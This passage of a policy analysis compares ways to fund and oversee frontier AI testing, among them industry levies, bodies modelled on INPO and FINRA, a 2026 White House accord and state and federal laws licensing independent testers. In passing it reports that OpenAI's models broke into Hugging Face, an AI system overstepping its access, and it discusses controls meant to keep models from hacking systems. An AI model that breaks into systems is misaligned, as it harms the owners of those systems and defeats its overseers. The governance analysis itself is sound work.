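The PCAOB sets its budget first and then divides it among those who pay, whereas a levy fixed as a percentage of developers' spending raises more or less money as that spending changes. If developers doubled their spending on data centres, the fund would receive twice as much money but might not have twice as many tests to run. If they halved it, the fund might have to dismiss testers while dangerous models were still arriving. Setting the budget first avoids both problems, but someone has to approve the budget.

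### Developers that don't pay

If a fund is voluntary, a developer can let its rivals pay and still benefit from better tests and public confidence in AI. The International Accord, through which clothing brands jointly pay for safety programmes in textile factories, charges on a sliding scale but depends on brands choosing to sign. There are so few large AI developers that one refusal could seriously reduce a fund's income and give the others a reason to leave.

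Supporters of opt-in fees can reply that taking part could become commercially valuable, for instance if governments bought only from developers whose models had been tested through the fund. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public purchasing, and Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge tested developers less. Both measures would give companies that sell to governments and large businesses a reason to take part, but a developer that gives its model away has less to lose by staying out.

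A compulsory levy can have stronger enforcement. Any PCAOB-registered auditor must check that a client has no overdue fee before signing a clean opinion on its accounts. Public companies need those opinions, so even a small debt can become a serious problem. A company can still challenge its bill, and an auditor can use a one-time exception if the client urgently needs to file a report. An AI law could similarly bar licensed testers from issuing a report to a developer in arrears, but this would work only if the developer needed the report to release or sell its model.

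A foreign developer of open-weight models might ignore the levy. The fund could still test its models, as CAISI tested DeepSeek's. Other developers may resent paying for this, but their money would also buy evidence about a competitor's weaknesses, and the public would get the test either way.

### Influence over the administrator

Having an administrator choose the tester instead of Northlight helps only if Northlight can't influence the administrator. An experiment in India provides some evidence that this change can work. Pollution auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central pool reported more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories, but that result depended on the factories not controlling the pool.

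Koivula and Tlaie's plan is the most exposed to developer influence, because the developers' own industry body would convene the founders and supply the first money. The founders could choose a cautious administrator or write a narrow remit before any outsider had a say. Independence could grow later, but the developers could also decline to contribute again. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and separate trustees must agree before a board member loses a contract. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies entirely on Meta to refill the trust.

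Their own design gives companies and testers no role in governing the administrator and sets fixed terms for members of the committee that assigns the work. This addresses influence through money and appointments, but not the subtler kind that the PCAOB's critics suspect, in which a powerful company persuades the overseer to soften a finding.

Audit firms see a draft of their PCAOB inspection report and have 30 days to contest it before the board. They can then ask the SEC to review the final findings before publication. A right of reply is sensible, since inspectors make mistakes, but the public can't see whether a finding was removed or why. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the firms' clients and Congress should ask what changed between the drafts and the published reports, and whether former employees of the four largest firms who now work for the PCAOB or the SEC stayed out of decisions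 about their old employer.

An AI fund could answer those questions by routinely publishing how many findings each developer challenged, how many changed, and the general reasons, keeping only the dangerous or commercially sensitive details secret. Readers would then know if Northlight won an unusual number of its objections.

### Competition law

Competing companies can get into legal trouble for making joint decisions, even with good intentions. If the leading developers met to set contributions and approve testers, they might exchange spending plans or release dates, or adopt entry requirements that only their favourite testers could meet. A rival that the fund treated badly could argue that the companies had used safety as an excuse to obstruct it.

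Koivula and Tlaie reply that an independent non-profit, with input from civil society as well as industry, would help address these concerns. They point out that a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran the AI Safety Fund. An outside administrator can collect each developer's figures without showing them to the others. This lowers the risk, but the companies would still have agreed among themselves on creating the fund and on its terms.

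A levy set by law is easier to defend, because Northlight and Harrow would be obeying the law and would not need to negotiate with each other. They might still lobby for a formula that hurt a smaller competitor. Exempting small developers from payment but not from testing, as with a waived user fee, would remove one way to do that.

### Political raids on the fund

The PCAOB is funded by industry rather than taxpayers, but federal budget limits still affect it. The White House budget office treats its funding as subject to "sequestration", a system of automatic limits on federal spending. In 2026 this held back $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of the PCAOB's budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The $22.8 million held back in 2025 became available in 2026, so sequestration delayed the PCAOB's use of that money by a year.

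The need for budget approval is a greater danger, because an official who can reject a wasteful budget can also underfund an overseer whose findings are inconvenient. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" on those who pay it and called oversight of the PCAOB a "crucial check" on its authority. But his argument has some force, since companies can't switch to a cheaper overseer and somebody has to stop the existing one from overcharging them.

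A law could limit that power by setting a minimum as well as a maximum budget, and by giving board members the same protection from dismissal that the director of a public institute would need. It could also restrict the money to testing and related research. The PCAOB's fee can't exceed its approved expenses, so it has little chance to build up a surplus that politicians might want to spend on something else. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would need more protection, because politicians would be more tempted to divert the large reserve that makes it resilient.

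Those rules would have helped the PCAOB more than its funding source did. Abolishing it required an act of Congress, and the attempt failed in the Senate, but the SEC was able to replace most of its board and shrink its budget on its own.

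## Self-regulatory organisations run by the industry

Under a levy, developers pay and someone else decides how to spend the money. In a self-regulatory organisation, the industry also writes the rules and enforces them on its members. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers have regulated themselves this way for decades. The AI industry has no comparable organisation yet, although six companies signed safety promises at the White House in September 2026, and three of them are planning a standards body.

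### The case for developers policing each other

The expertise needed to test advanced models has increasingly moved into private companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out. An engineer who built Northlight's system for monitoring AI agents would know where to look for gaps in Harrow's, and few officials would.

Developers also have a reason to worry about each other's mistakes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's rivals came under political pressure too, and by the end of September their chief executives were at the White House making promises about their own models. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters that day, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and predicted that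 they would police each other.

An industry body can pay industry salaries at very little cost to taxpayers, and it can often change a technical rule faster than a legislature can. A company may also tell its peers about a near miss that it would hide from a prosecutor.

### From membership to punishment

If Northlight joined such an organisation, it would sign an agreement to obey the rules and pay yearly dues, usually based on its size. The organisation's staff and committees of members would draft the rules, such as a requirement to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. A supervising agency would approve each rule or send it back.

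Inspectors would then visit Northlight, read its records and interview its employees. If they found that it had released Lumen without a required test, a panel would hear the case and could reprimand, fine or expel the company. Northlight could appeal to the agency and then to a court. Expulsion is a serious threat only if a company needs to be a member to do business.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other in private

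American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Around 2010, INPO had about 400 staff and an annual budget of about $100 million for roughly 100 reactors. Six AI companies could fund a body of that size by paying about $17 million each a year, so money is not the main obstacle.

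About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, examines equipment and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but it has shown them to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, with each company named.

INPO cannot fine anyone. Its influence comes partly from the industry's mutual insurer, which requires membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, can also read INPO's reports and shut down a plant. The operators, the "hostages" in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, also share liability by law. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

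Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and weakness of this arrangement. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

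American reactors ran at less than 60 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and have run at around 90 per cent since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had financial reasons to keep reactors running. INPO and the NRC still failed to catch serious damage in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel.

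### Brokers answer to FINRA in public

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007. Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA has about 4,000 staff, spends more than $1 billion a year and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. The firms provide most of its funding through charges based on their revenue, trading and number of registered staff.

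FINRA's own examiners visit every firm at least once every four years and riskier ones more often. FINRA can fine firms, suspend people and bar them from the industry, and it publishes the results. In 2021 it imposed its largest penalty, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, though the Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

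FINRA's worst failures involved large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, years before the SEC stopped him. It also failed to stop Bernard Madoff, though it had overseen his brokerage and he had sat on the board of its predecessor. Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's remit, and the SEC also missed it.

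Everyday misconduct is a better test of self-regulation than rare frauds, and FINRA's published records let outsiders study it. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA catches many offenders, but the industry often rehires them. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

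### The Frontier Model Forum and its possible successor

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing, supports safety research and helps members share information about threats. It has no power to inspect or punish its members, so a developer that ignores the guidance risks only minor damage to its reputation.

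In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger scheme modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. That month the Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

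After the government's plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without it. In September they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, with no government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The planners disagreed about whether it should also run tests itself, since CAISI already does so but may lack the resources to cover everything. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors,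 and someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

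- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

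The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
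| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish. The last commitment is weaker still, because the White House said that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) noted that the task force and the companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

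The accord also has no rules on who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the objection is correct. Northlight could hire a friendly consultancy on 31 December, ask it to examine one minor control and truthfully report that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, which already has outside evaluators, may not need to change much.

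The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord is not yet a self-regulatory organisation, because it has no dues, shared staff or common rulebook, and no company inspects another. Each company hires its own auditor, so in practice the accord extends the developer-pays model to companies that had not yet adopted it. Regular meetings on standards could lead to joint rule-making, but the companies would still need someone to enforce the rules.

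| | INPO | FINRA | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Every operator in practice, because of insurance | Almost every broker serving the public, by law | Nobody; six companies signed | Undecided |
| Who checks members | Its own staff and people on loan from other operators | Its own examiners | Each company's team and chosen auditor | Outside testers, perhaps its own staff too |
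| What the public learns | Very little | Penalties and individuals' records | Whatever each company publishes | Undecided |
| Penalties | Poor ratings, higher premiums, pressure from peers | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None | Undecided |
| Government backing | The NRC can shut a plant | The SEC supervises it | A task force that agrees dates | None planned |

### A few fierce rivals

Nuclear operators had less to fear from sharing secrets than AI developers do. Many were regional utilities that did not compete for customers, so their engineers could inspect each other's plants without putting business at risk. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI developer might come home with ideas worth billions of dollars. An AI body would therefore need permanent examiners like FINRA's, with limits on later working for rivals of the companies they had examined. It would also need excellent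 security. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an organisation with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Having so few members also makes discipline harder. FINRA can expel one broker and keep thousands of others. An AI body that expelled one of its few members would lose a large share of its dues and its only means of observing that company. Members might also hesitate to punish a rival severely because the rival would later vote on their cases. A board with a majority of outsiders, as at FINRA, would reduce that problem, and a supervising agency could hear appeals.

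Shared liability is weaker in AI than in nuclear power. The Hugging Face break-in caused political trouble for the whole industry, but the class action that Duball describes is against OpenAI. Its competitors would owe no damages and might gain customers. A law could copy the nuclear arrangement by making every large developer contribute when the damages from an AI disaster exceed the responsible company's insurance. Developers would then have a financial reason to demand better testing from the most careless among them. They would also object, with some justification, to paying for a rival they could not control, so the law would have to give their joint body the power to inspect that rival.

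Voluntary membership leaves gaps. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any foreign developer. INPO avoids this problem because its members need insurance. Hassabis's plan to make testing a condition of release in the United States would close the gaps for AI, but it would need legal force. It might also raise constitutional problems, since a private body would exercise something close to government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on whether an AI equivalent would survive such a challenge. The scheme would be safer in court if a government agency reviewed the harshest penalties before they took effect.

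The most important missing condition is a regulator that can step in when peer pressure fails. American chemical manufacturers tried to do without one when they launched a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. In its early years, the programme had no real way to punish members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Some companies may have joined for the reputation. The White House accord carries the same risk, because a careless developer can sign it and gain as much credit as a careful one.

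The US government is not currently offering a regulator. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, Congress is deadlocked, and the draft order that might have created a supervised body lacked enough support within the administration. 李 reports that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stalled the order. Both later signed the accord, which commits them to much less.

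The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes instead that industry fund shared testing tools, while only money from outside the industry funds the work of defining what counts as safe. Developers could then contribute their knowledge without setting the pass mark for their own models. This seems more promising than letting them run the whole system, and the Standards Authority could take on the shared testing tools now. Someone else would still have to fund and write the safety requirements.

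### When does a safety rule become a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by their effect on competition, an approach known as the "rule of reason".

A shared method for testing models should usually be safe from antitrust challenge under this approach. If Northlight and Harrow agreed to hold back their next models until March, they would face much greater legal risk, even if both feared what the models could do. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes a test falls between a shared testing method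 and an agreed delay. It could delay a release, but each company would still compete to pass sooner.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. No court has yet ruled on whether there was an agreement.

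One proposed answer is an antitrust exemption for AI, which senators tried to add to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice-chair of the AI task force, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

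Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many did want guidance, however. A group of companies can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

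A review letter looks like enough for common tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors, provided that independent staff handle each company's secrets and outsiders can qualify on the same terms. But it would not prevent private lawsuits. FINRA has stronger protection because the SEC supervises it under federal law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally have been illegal price-fixing, were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to oversee them. A Standards Authority without government oversight could not claim immunity on that ground.

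## Accredited private testers licensed by government

Under a licensing scheme, a public body would approve private testers, which American lawmakers call independent verification organisations (IVOs). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead want their planned Standards Authority to certify auditors without government oversight. By December 2026, California and Connecticut had passed laws for approving IVOs, Illinois had required yearly audits without licensing the auditors, and a bill in Congress would both require assessments and license the testers.

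### The case for licensed competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants, licenses private organisations that can achieve them, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed organisation. Because these organisations compete for customers, they have a reason to develop better and faster tests. The government can withdraw an organisation's licence if it becomes too lenient.

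Licensing several private testers could shorten the wait for a developer in a hurry. If a single public institute were busy testing Harrow's model, Lumen would have to wait, but one of five licensed testers would probably have staff available. A private tester could also pay more than AISI's salary cap allows. The licensing office would need staff with enough expertise to judge the testers, but fewer than it would need to test every model itself.

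Developers have been surprisingly receptive. OpenAI backed both of California's new laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Amodei went further in a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a certain size for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a power to block the release of models that failed. The public also seems to like the idea. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 per cent of Americans viewed IVOs positively, though it came from Fathom, the group that sponsored California's IVO bill.

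A New York City law offers some evidence that a legal requirement can create a supply of testers. The law, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) credits it with much of the growth in AI auditing firms. But Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted audit results. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken it.

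### From a standard to a certificate

Trust in a private tester depends on a chain of organisations. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes the requirements for a competent tester. An accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or A2LA in the United States, sends assessors to check whether a tester meets those requirements. Accreditors from other countries review the accreditor. The tester then examines a product and writes a report, and a certifier may issue a certificate based on that report.

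Most testing laboratories seek accreditation under the ISO/IEC 17025 standard. Suppose a laboratory applied for accreditation to test whether models help people make biological weapons. The assessors would examine its staff's training, its records, its handling of secrets and any threats to its impartiality. They would also ask how it had validated its method and how uncertain its results were, and watch it run a test. The accreditation would cover only the tests on an agreed list, so the laboratory couldn't use it to sell tests of models' hacking ability.

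ISO/IEC 17025 contains no pass mark, so the assessors would not decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. They would also lack a reliable standard for checking measurements, because nobody has a model whose dangerous abilities are fully known to serve as a reference, the way a known weight does for scales. METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large this problem can be. An accredited laboratory would have to report the uncertainty, but accreditation would not help it determine which estimate was right.

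The standard expects laboratories to compare their results with others' where they can. For AI, an accreditor could train a model to have a particular ability, hide that ability, and send the model to several laboratories to see which ones find it. This would test a laboratory's skill more directly than inspecting its paperwork.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers a different service, which is certifying how a company manages AI under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Certification firms must use auditors who understand AI, give them enough time and keep them impartial. The auditors check whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance, and they can do this without testing a model. Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord, gave Anthropic an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. A customer could reasonably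 take the certificate as evidence that Anthropic manages AI in an orderly way, but it is little help in judging whether Claude could help someone attack a power station.

A government that wanted private laboratories to test models could borrow much of ISO/IEC 17025. It would still have to decide which dangers to test for and what results should stop a release.

### What the states have enacted

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit rule applies to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing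 catastrophic risks. The rest of the law starts in January 2027 according to DLA Piper, or January 2028 according to another law firm, Cooley.

The state does not approve the auditors. A May version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Northlight would decide whether its own candidates met these requirements, and the state could object only afterwards.

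It might also struggle to find grounds for an objection. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full audit report. Northlight would redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its secrets or public safety, then send the state the rest. An Illinois official could then face the same difficulty as the readers of METR's November assessment.

California has taken the opposite approach, approving testers but explicitly not requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no deadline for approving the first IVO, although some accounts treat 2028 as that deadline. IVOs may charge developers market rates but can't accept payment that depends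 on the result.

The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This will bring in useful knowledge, but it also lets developers help write the entry rules for their own testers. The agency must also consider whether an IVO depends operationally on the company it is assessing, which is likely to cause disputes over free computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Reading the rule strictly could exclude a tester that needed such help, but reading it loosely could make it meaningless.

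A companion law, AB 1405, will create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes fees, conduct rules and a way to report misconduct, but no examination of an auditor's skill. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version offered stronger protection by also barring them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

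The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. It had complained in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 partly supplies the conduct rules. The complaint about standards is still valid, because approved testers need standards to test against.

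Connecticut has gone less far. In May 2026 its legislature passed a pilot (HB 5222, according to Kalkar and colleagues) that lets the state choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which began as SB 384, requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether IVOs are feasible, what they would cost and whether to license them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a House bill, HB 797, for the same study.

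### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry resistance to the "aggressive auditing regime". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee. Making CAISI the licensing body would also have been awkward in a year when the administration changed the centre's director, name and publishing practice.

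On 23 July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and President Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety. But it is the most detailed American plan for licensed testers, and it shows what drafting such a plan involves.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts a new under secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of licensing testers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary could license it only after finding the whole plan adequate. A developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would then hire a licensed tester "of its choice",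 according to a favourable account by the Foundation for American Innovation.

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the text before an official saw it. The public would get a redacted version. If the under secretary, the attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought the developer had removed too much, the under secretary would review the redactions within 30 days. METR had no such official to appeal to in November.

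| Measure | Who needs an assessment | Who approves the assessor | How often | From when | Legal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Developers earning over $500m a year | Nobody | Yearly | 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | A state agency | When a developer chooses | Criteria due by January 2028 | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody; it governs who may do certain audits | A state agency keeps the register | No schedule | January 2029 | None |
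| FRONTIER Act, lower tier (proposed) | Developers with over $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending in three years | Nobody | Yearly | A year after enactment | None |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier (proposed) | Developers with over $5bn revenue and $10bn AI spending in three years | Under secretary of commerce | At least every six months | A year after the first suitable IVO gets its licence | Immunity for the IVO, none for the developer |

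In every scheme with mandatory or voluntary assessments, the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Where the government approves assessors, the developer has fewer to choose from, but the assessor still depends on the developer.

The upper tier would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence at the end of 2027, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand, which would at least expose a shortage.

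*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* mainly objects that the bill does little to establish the office that would implement it. The bill introduces the under secretary in a clause of its definitions. Developers' registration fees would cover the cost of running the register, but not the far harder work of judging IVOs' methods. A weak office could license poor testers because it couldn't tell them from good ones.

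The bill would also let IVOs decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is the bill's standard for "acceptable" mitigation. Kalkar and colleagues think private testers shouldn't make that decision. A tester can estimate how much Lumen would help someone build a weapon, but it has no special authority to say how many new medicines would justify that risk. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks need intervention and testers to apply the criteria.

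### Which measures reach a model before release?

None of the enacted laws requires developers to let outsiders test each new model before release. In Illinois, an auditor checks compliance once a year, and California developers don't have to use independent verification organizations (IVOs) at all.

Illinois does have an indirect way to enforce outside testing before release. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they must follow those frameworks. If Northlight promised in its framework to get an outside test before every release, the yearly auditor would check that it had done so. But Northlight could also promise very little. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement before or at the time of release. A developer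 could therefore publish this information on launch day, too late to stop the release.

The FRONTIER Act's upper tier comes closest to pre-deployment testing. Its IVOs would assess risks from models a developer used only internally, and would have to report within seven days if a new ability made an earlier clean finding out of date. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or release for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

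An attentive IVO could therefore stop Lumen before launch, but it would not have to examine Lumen by then. A simple amendment could require the IVO to state, before each major release, whether it had tested the version customers would receive. Amodei's proposal would go further and allow release only if the model passed the test.

The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary names Illinois's law as a target. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years could need an audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal bill's spending threshold. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who argues that basing the threshold on investment protects smaller innovators. Such a threshold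 could also miss a company that had found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

### Britain tries to build the market first

The British government is trying to increase the supply of testers before it requires anyone to hire them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses "assurance" to cover testing, auditing and other ways of checking AI. An earlier government study estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold such services, of which 84 specialised in them. Very few of those firms would know how to test whether an unreleased frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

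The department considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods, but it judged that the standards were not ready and preferred to start with individual assessors. A group drawn from industry, professional bodies and others would write a code of ethics and work out what skills an AI assessor needs, as a step towards professional certification or registration. The group would also consider what information developers should give assessors. The government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods, with applications planned for spring 2026.

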